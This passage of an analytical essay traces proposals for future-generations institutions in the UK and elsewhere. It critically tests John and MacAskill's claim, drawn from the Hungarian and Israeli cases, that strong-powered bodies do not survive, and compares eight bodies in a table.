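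Jones and colleagues report, citing Nesbit and Illés, that the abolition left Welsh politicians with a "shared understanding of the fragility of a purely administrative structure". The politicians gave their own commissioner a basis in law in 2015.

For the UK as a whole, Jones and colleagues recommended that a new institution have no substantive powers "at least initially". It could monitor legislation, do research and advise the government. They wanted to start with an all-party parliamentary group, an informal association of members from different parties who share an interest. Later, Parliament would set up a joint committee of both houses to check every government bill for its effects on future generations, as an existing committee does for human rights. They also wanted ministers to describe the long-term risks of each bill in its explanatory notes.

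Jones, O'Brien and Ryan insisted that any new institution should have an explicit mandate to consider existential risks from technology. They said that only Israel's commission had been responsible for technological risks, because the notes to its founding law mentioned genetic engineering. This conflicts with their own description of Finland's committee, which has to cover the effects of technology on society. But they were right that environmental offices like Hungary's would not deal with such risks unless told to.

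### Read's Guardians

Jones and colleagues rejected a much bolder proposal by Rupert Read, a philosopher at the University of East Anglia, who had drawn the opposite lesson from Hungary. In *Guardians of the Future*, Read (2012) called the independent Commissioner the most inspiring precedent in the world but thought he had too little power, because parliament could still pass harmful laws over his objections. Read gave little weight to the Commissioner's right to petition the Constitutional Court, which later became the deputies' most effective tool.

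János Zlinszky, Fülöp's right-hand man, largely agreed with Read. He told Read that an ombudsman is a watchdog and not a guard dog, and that an ombudsman's warnings only work if the public and its representatives already want to do the right thing. Zlinszky called that assumption "a naively idealistic view of ourselves". He thought a right to veto legislation would be enough to change this, and cited Israel as evidence that it could work. He also knew by then that the Hungarian office was about to lose its independence.

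Read proposed a third house of Parliament, with perhaps twelve Guardians chosen by lot. They could veto new laws that threatened the basic needs of future people, and force a review of existing ones. He preferred a lottery to elections because it would keep the Guardians free of party pressure, and because future people cannot choose their own representatives. The Guardians would train for almost a year before taking office, and the Supreme Court could stop them if they exceeded their remit.

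Jones and colleagues replied that "institutions with veto powers did not last long". But of the six institutions they studied, only Israel's had anything like a veto, and it was suspensive. They also shared another critic's doubts about choosing Guardians by lot. They noted that Read wanted local Guardians too, but did not discuss his suggestion that these might operate for about seven years before the national ones began, which would have partly addressed their worry about too much power too early.

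Read had also anticipated the objection that his proposal was unrealistic. He wrote that the campaigners for the Genocide Convention demanded what they thought necessary, and got it, rather than settling for an ombudsman for victims of genocide. The comparison is not close, though. As Jones and colleagues point out, the British Parliament can repeal any statute, so the Guardians would need the consent of every later parliament, including those whose laws they had blocked. According to Hanton, who reported on the proposal's launch in the House of Commons, Read accepted that it was unlikely to succeed soon.

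Anderson took a position between the two. He also studied Hungary, Finland and Wales, and recommended a House of Lords committee and a UK Commissioner for Future Generations, who would begin in an advisory role.

### What happened to the British proposals

When the paper appeared, its first recommendation had already been carried out. Cambridge students set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in October 2017, after a research project on other countries' institutions. Jones and O'Brien were part of the team, and the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) agreed to provide the secretariat. Membership grew from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021.

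The fullest account of the results comes from a former head of the secretariat, weeatquince (2025), in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*. He credits the group with half of the work that led to a House of Lords committee on risk management and a government promise to review how it assesses risks. The government has since begun to look at some risks over five years instead of two. He calls the changes incremental overall. He has also lowered his rating of another success, the Scottish government's plan for a future generations commissioner, because little has come of it. These are estimates of his own work, though he revised them downwards.

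The group had made no political enemies because it lacked power, but it still lapsed in March 2024. Its only remaining member of staff had left to look after her family, and there was no money to replace her. It registered again in November 2025 and held a joint event with Ukrainian parliamentarians the following month.

The group also campaigned for a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, introduced by Lord Bird, the founder of the *Big Issue* magazine. The first version, listed by UK Parliament (2019), proposed a joint parliamentary committee and a commissioner who would advise, assist and oversee public bodies. By the 2021–22 session, Bird was proposing a commission instead of a commissioner. The bill followed a Welsh model rather than the Hungarian one. In the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022), Bird said it had begun "very much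 as an imitation" of the Welsh act. It had an indirect connection to Hungary through FDSD, which helped to draft it and had made Fülöp a trustee in 2016.

The House of Lords passed the bill in February 2022, but the Commons did not make it law before the session ended. Bird reintroduced it that July, and Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2022-23* lists that version as no longer before Parliament.

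Campaigners have since returned to something closer to the Finnish model. The UK Youth Climate Coalition's *Giving Youth a Voice in Our Future* (2026) describes a March 2026 event at which civic groups called for a parliamentary Committee for the Future. Some MPs were already planning one. In 2018, Jones and colleagues had recommended a joint committee as a longer-term goal.

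## John and MacAskill's sentence on Hungary and whether it holds, 2020 to 2026

Jones, O'Brien and Ryan wrote about British policy, but longtermists elsewhere soon took up their reading of Hungary. In 2020 Tyler John, a doctoral student in philosophy at Rutgers University, and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and leading advocate of longtermism, released *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a working paper on how governments could take better account of the distant future. John and MacAskill mention Hungary in only one sentence, but it contains all the evidence they give for the order in which they want reforms to happen.

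John and MacAskill recommend three moderate reforms that they think governments could adopt at once. The first is independent research institutions that report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policy. The second is permanent "futures assemblies" of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, who would serve for about two years on a legislator's salary and give non-binding advice on behalf of future generations. The third is a posterity impact statement, similar to the environmental assessments developers already prepare, for any bill with significant effects beyond the next two to four years.

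John and MacAskill call these soft-power reforms, meaning that they work through information, advice or publicity rather than compulsion. The impact statements are a partial exception, because one version would require legislators to pay an insurance premium to cover the damage they expected their bills to cause.

For the coming decades and centuries, John and MacAskill hope for a much stronger institution, an upper house of parliament devoted entirely to future generations. No bill could become law without its consent. A lottery would choose the members, some of them from among experts, and their pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later. John and MacAskill admit that this is speculative, and that it would need a more long-term political culture than any modern country has.

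### The sentence and where it came from

John and MacAskill use Hungary to explain why the upper house has to wait. They say that soft-power reforms are feasible now and that a new government is less likely to repeal them. They cite Hungary's commissioner of 2008–2012 and Israel's of 2001–2006 as signs that institutions that can block laws, or have similarly decisive powers, are for now "too partisan to survive an election cycle". They conclude that more modest reforms may have to come first, to signal that the long term matters and to prepare for stronger ones. Their footnote cites only Jones, O'Brien and Ryan.

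The paper became a chapter in *The Long View* (Cargill and John 2021), a collection of essays from Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors and where John was head of research. The chapter kept the sentence about Hungary unchanged but cut "and energetic" from the next sentence, where the draft had looked forward to "powerful and energetic" institutions. The Hungarian example thus reached people who might fund such reforms, with no added detail.

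John had already made the argument, without mentioning Hungary, in a March 2020 talk, *Representing future generations*. He said that more energetic reforms would probably be repealed if they passed at that time. But he also saw "a very important place" for riskier reforms in small jurisdictions, so that others could learn from the results. He and MacAskill left this second point out of the paper, though Hungary in 2008 was arguably such an experiment.

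### Powers, partisanship and dates

John and MacAskill's description of powers fits Israel better than Hungary. Israel's commissioner could delay bills with a suspensive veto, but Hungary's independent Commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, could not, because he could take direct legal measures only against polluters and individual administrative decisions.

The broader category of "hard power" suits the independent Commissioner better. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, applies the term to any instrument that stops politicians from simply ignoring the interests of future generations. His examples are a right to take legal action, a suspensive veto, and recommendations that require a written justification from anyone who departs from them. The Commissioner had hard powers by this definition. But so does the Welsh commissioner, whose recommendations public bodies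 may refuse if they give reasons, and it would be odd to call that power decisive.

John had described this kind of office differently. In November 2019 he posted a list of 33 possible reforms titled *Institutions for Future Generations*, the same title as the Oxford volume. He wrote that an ombudsperson lacks formal sanctioning power and has to rely on suggestion, persuasion and legal cases. That is a fair description of Fülöp's office.

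The charge of partisanship is also hard to reconcile with the support both offices had at the start. Hungary's parliament backed its office almost unanimously, and Rose and Hoffmann report that Israel's commission had broad support in the Knesset. The later dispute in Israel was between elected politicians and the experts they had appointed, and it does not seem to have divided the parties.

Fidesz's behaviour is better evidence of partisanship. In 2007 it wanted an ombudsman who could investigate authorities under its rivals' control, and it demoted him once it controlled those authorities. If this is what John and MacAskill mean, the problem is that parties like a watchdog more when they are in opposition than when they are in government. But a purely advisory body could face the same problem if it embarrassed ministers often enough.

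The dates do not fit the sentence very well either. Hungary's independent office lasted about twenty months after the April 2010 election, although its total span of three years and seven months was just short of a four-year parliamentary term. Israel's commissioner stayed in office through the 2003 general election until his term ended in 2006.

Still, the first Hungarian parliament elected after the office opened did demote it, and this is probably all John and MacAskill meant. A more serious problem is that they say the office ended in 2012, as Jones and colleagues had, and don't mention the deputy commissioner. Anyone who knew the case only from their paper would think the office had disappeared.

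### Strong and weak bodies compared

The sentence matters mainly for its causal claim that strong powers make such institutions less likely to last. Testing this claim requires comparing strong bodies with weak ones. John and MacAskill had plenty of cases available, since each of the eight bodies below appears in their paper, in John's talk or in the study by Jones and colleagues.

| Body | Powers | What happened to it |
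|---|---|---|
| Hungary's independent Commissioner | Strong: legal action, but no veto | Demoted after less than four years |
| Israel's commissioner | Strong: suspensive veto in practice | Post left vacant after five years, abolished in 2010 |
| Wales's commissioner | In between: public bodies must answer recommendations | At work since 2016 |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Weak: research and advice | At work since 1993 |
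| Scotland's Futures Forum | Weak: research and debate | At work since 2005 |
| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | Weak: research and training | At work since 2009 |
| UK Sustainable Development Commission | Weak: scrutiny and advice | Lost its funding in a decision of 2010, closed in March 2011 |
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Weak: studies for Congress | Closed in 1995 after 23 years |

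The Office of Technology Assessment, which John and MacAskill present as a model for the research institutions they propose, counts against their claim that soft-power reforms are less likely to be repealed. It produced 750 studies for the US Congress, on subjects from health to space technology. A 1990 study found that 91 percent of congressional staff considered its reports useful or very useful, and another analysis credited its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion. The office had no power to compel anyone, but Congress still closed it less than a year after the Republicans won control of both houses. John and MacAskill regret the closure and mention attempts to bring the office back, but they do not discuss it when they make their claim about soft-power reforms a few pages later.

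Something similar happened to the UK Sustainable Development Commission, which could only advise and lost its funding after a new government took office. So two advisory bodies fell soon after a change of government, which is what John and MacAskill expect to happen to strong bodies.

Four of the eight bodies in the table fell. If Wales counts as weak, both of the strong bodies are among those four, but chance alone would produce this result about one time in five, because six of the 28 possible pairs contain two bodies that fell. If Wales counts as strong, two of the three strong bodies fell, and chance would produce a result at least as bad for strong bodies half the time. Even these figures make the comparison look stronger than it is, since nobody chose the cases at random and the countries differ in many other ways. For example, Singapore's centre has never faced a new ruling party.

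John and MacAskill get more support from a comparison of how long the bodies lasted. The two weak bodies that ended had lasted about ten and 23 years, while the two strong ones lasted less than four and about five. But a weak body can last without achieving much. Rose and Hoffmann describe Malta's Guardian of Future Generations, a five-member commission set up under a 2012 law, as largely symbolic. All its members resigned in April 2015 because they had too few resources to do their job, and the commission had no regular membership again until December 2016. Its budget is now €70,000 a year.

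A larger sample is of limited help. Rose found 25 bodies in democracies around the world that represent future generations, counting the Hungarian office before and after the merger as separate cases. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites his study as showing that almost all of them have only soft powers, and that the Welsh commissioner is the only one still operating with hard powers. This might be because strong bodies don't last long, but it might also be because governments seldom create them.

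### Why Fidesz demoted the office

The simplest rival explanation is that Fidesz won enough seats in 2010 to rewrite the constitution, and reorganised the state as it did so. Rose and Hoffmann favour this explanation, writing that the broad majority of 2007 was "useless against the two-thirds majority of the Orbán government". An office with fewer powers would have been no safer from a parliament that could change any law.

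The same reform also demoted the minorities ombudsman, whose powers were weaker than Fülöp's, and abolished the post of data protection ombudsman. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken EU law by ending the data protection ombudsman's term early. The court accepted that a country may replace one kind of supervisory authority with another, but said that it must let the incumbent serve out his term, because he would otherwise not be independent. No comparable EU rule protected Fülöp. The case suggests that the government was willing to remove independent officials even where EU law prohibited it, and makes it less likely that the reform was aimed at Fülöp in particular.

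Business interests may also have played a part. Rose and Hoffmann say Fülöp reportedly met resistance, and had to do a lot of persuading, when environmental protection conflicted with economic interests. His dispute with a wealthy supporter of the government may be another sign of this. Of the three explanations, this one fits best with John and MacAskill's, because companies have more to fear from an ombudsman who can take them to court than from one who writes reports. But Fülöp rarely went to court, and nobody has produced evidence that a company asked for the merger.

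John and MacAskill could reply that a two-thirds majority explains how Fidesz was able to demote the office, but not why it wanted to. Later events support this reply. Fidesz removed the power to sue polluters and the right to open investigations, but kept a deputy who could write opinions and speak to the press. It then left that weaker office in place for the fourteen years until it lost power in 2026. This is a cleaner comparison than any in the table because the country and the ruling party stay the same and mainly the office's powers and independence change. It is probably the best evidence for John and MacAskill's view, but they could not use it because they treated the office as having ended in 2012.

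The comparison is not conclusive, however. Civic groups had campaigned to save the office, and the minorities ombudsman, whose powers had been weaker from the start, also lost his independence and survived as a deputy. The comparison shows that Fidesz could tolerate a weak office for future generations, but not that it would have left a weak but independent one alone.

### Other proposals and later assessments

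Members of Effective Altruism Sweden drew the same lesson about early power in their proposals. Savén and the rest of the team looked at institutions in other countries and interviewed more than twenty people about Swedish politics. They concluded that institutions with a lot of power early on "have not lasted long", and that soft power is preferable, at least at first.

Yet one of Savén and colleagues' main recommendations was an ombudsman for future generations, who would investigate, give opinions and propose legislation but could not make binding rulings. They expected the post to be hard to create but likely to last, because Swedish ombudsmen generally do. It would closely resemble Hungary's deputy commissioner, except that the Swedish official would presumably not need a superior's permission to investigate. They also proposed a cross-party network in parliament, which would be much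 easier to set up and was modelled on the British group for future generations.

In July 2020 the physicist Jess Riedel criticised John and MacAskill's paper from the standpoint of public choice, the branch of economics that assumes people in politics pursue their own interests. Riedel asked what would stop interest groups with short-term aims from capturing the new research institutions, and why members of a futures assembly would work for future people if nobody could reward or punish them for it. Riedel also suspected that opponents of a project would use posterity impact statements to delay it for unrelated reasons, as they often do with environmental impact statements.

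John replied that professional associations or a lottery could choose the researchers. He also thought that most citizens already care somewhat about future people, so an assembly mainly has to free them from electoral and party pressures. He found the objection to impact statements the hardest to answer, and suggested that an independent research body might write them. Riedel's criticism is also relevant to the Hungarian example, because John and MacAskill judge institutions partly by whether they survive. An interest group that has captured a weak institution has reason to keep it going, so survival alone is not a good sign.

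Two reports published in 2026 return to Hungary and Israel. Averchenkova and colleagues wrote theirs for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. They nearly repeat John and MacAskill's sentence, saying that both offices had hard powers, seemed too intrusive, and were "dissolved in 2005 and 2011". This is wrong about Hungary, whose deputy commissioner appears in their own table of existing institutions. They conclude that governments should have to consider an institution's advice at critical stages of policymaking and explain in public when they do not follow it. The seven practitioners, researchers and advocates they interviewed mentioned support from several parties more consistently than any other protection, though Hungary's office had that support in 2007 and it did not protect the office sufficiently.

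The other report is Rose and Hoffmann's atlas for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Its entries on Hungary and Israel draw on Rose's 2025 article in *Policy Studies* about the design, feasibility and viability of such guardians. According to the atlas, Israel's commission "ultimately fell victim to its own strength", whereas Hungary's office lost its independence when the Orbán government reformed the constitution. If this is right, only Israel, of John and MacAskill's two examples, supports their point about powers.

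Wales provides some evidence for their advice to start small. When the UK government stopped funding the Sustainable Development Commission, the Welsh government appointed Peter Davies, a former member of that commission, to a new post as Sustainable Futures Commissioner. He helped prepare for the statutory commissioner who took over in 2016. That commissioner has no veto, but in 2019 she played a key part in stopping a £1.4 billion motorway scheme near Newport. The first minister confirmed that the law behind her office had been instrumental in the decision. Several people Averchenkova and colleagues interviewed now want the office to have stronger enforcement powers, such as the right to bring legal challenges against public bodies, which Hungary's independent Commissioner had from the beginning.
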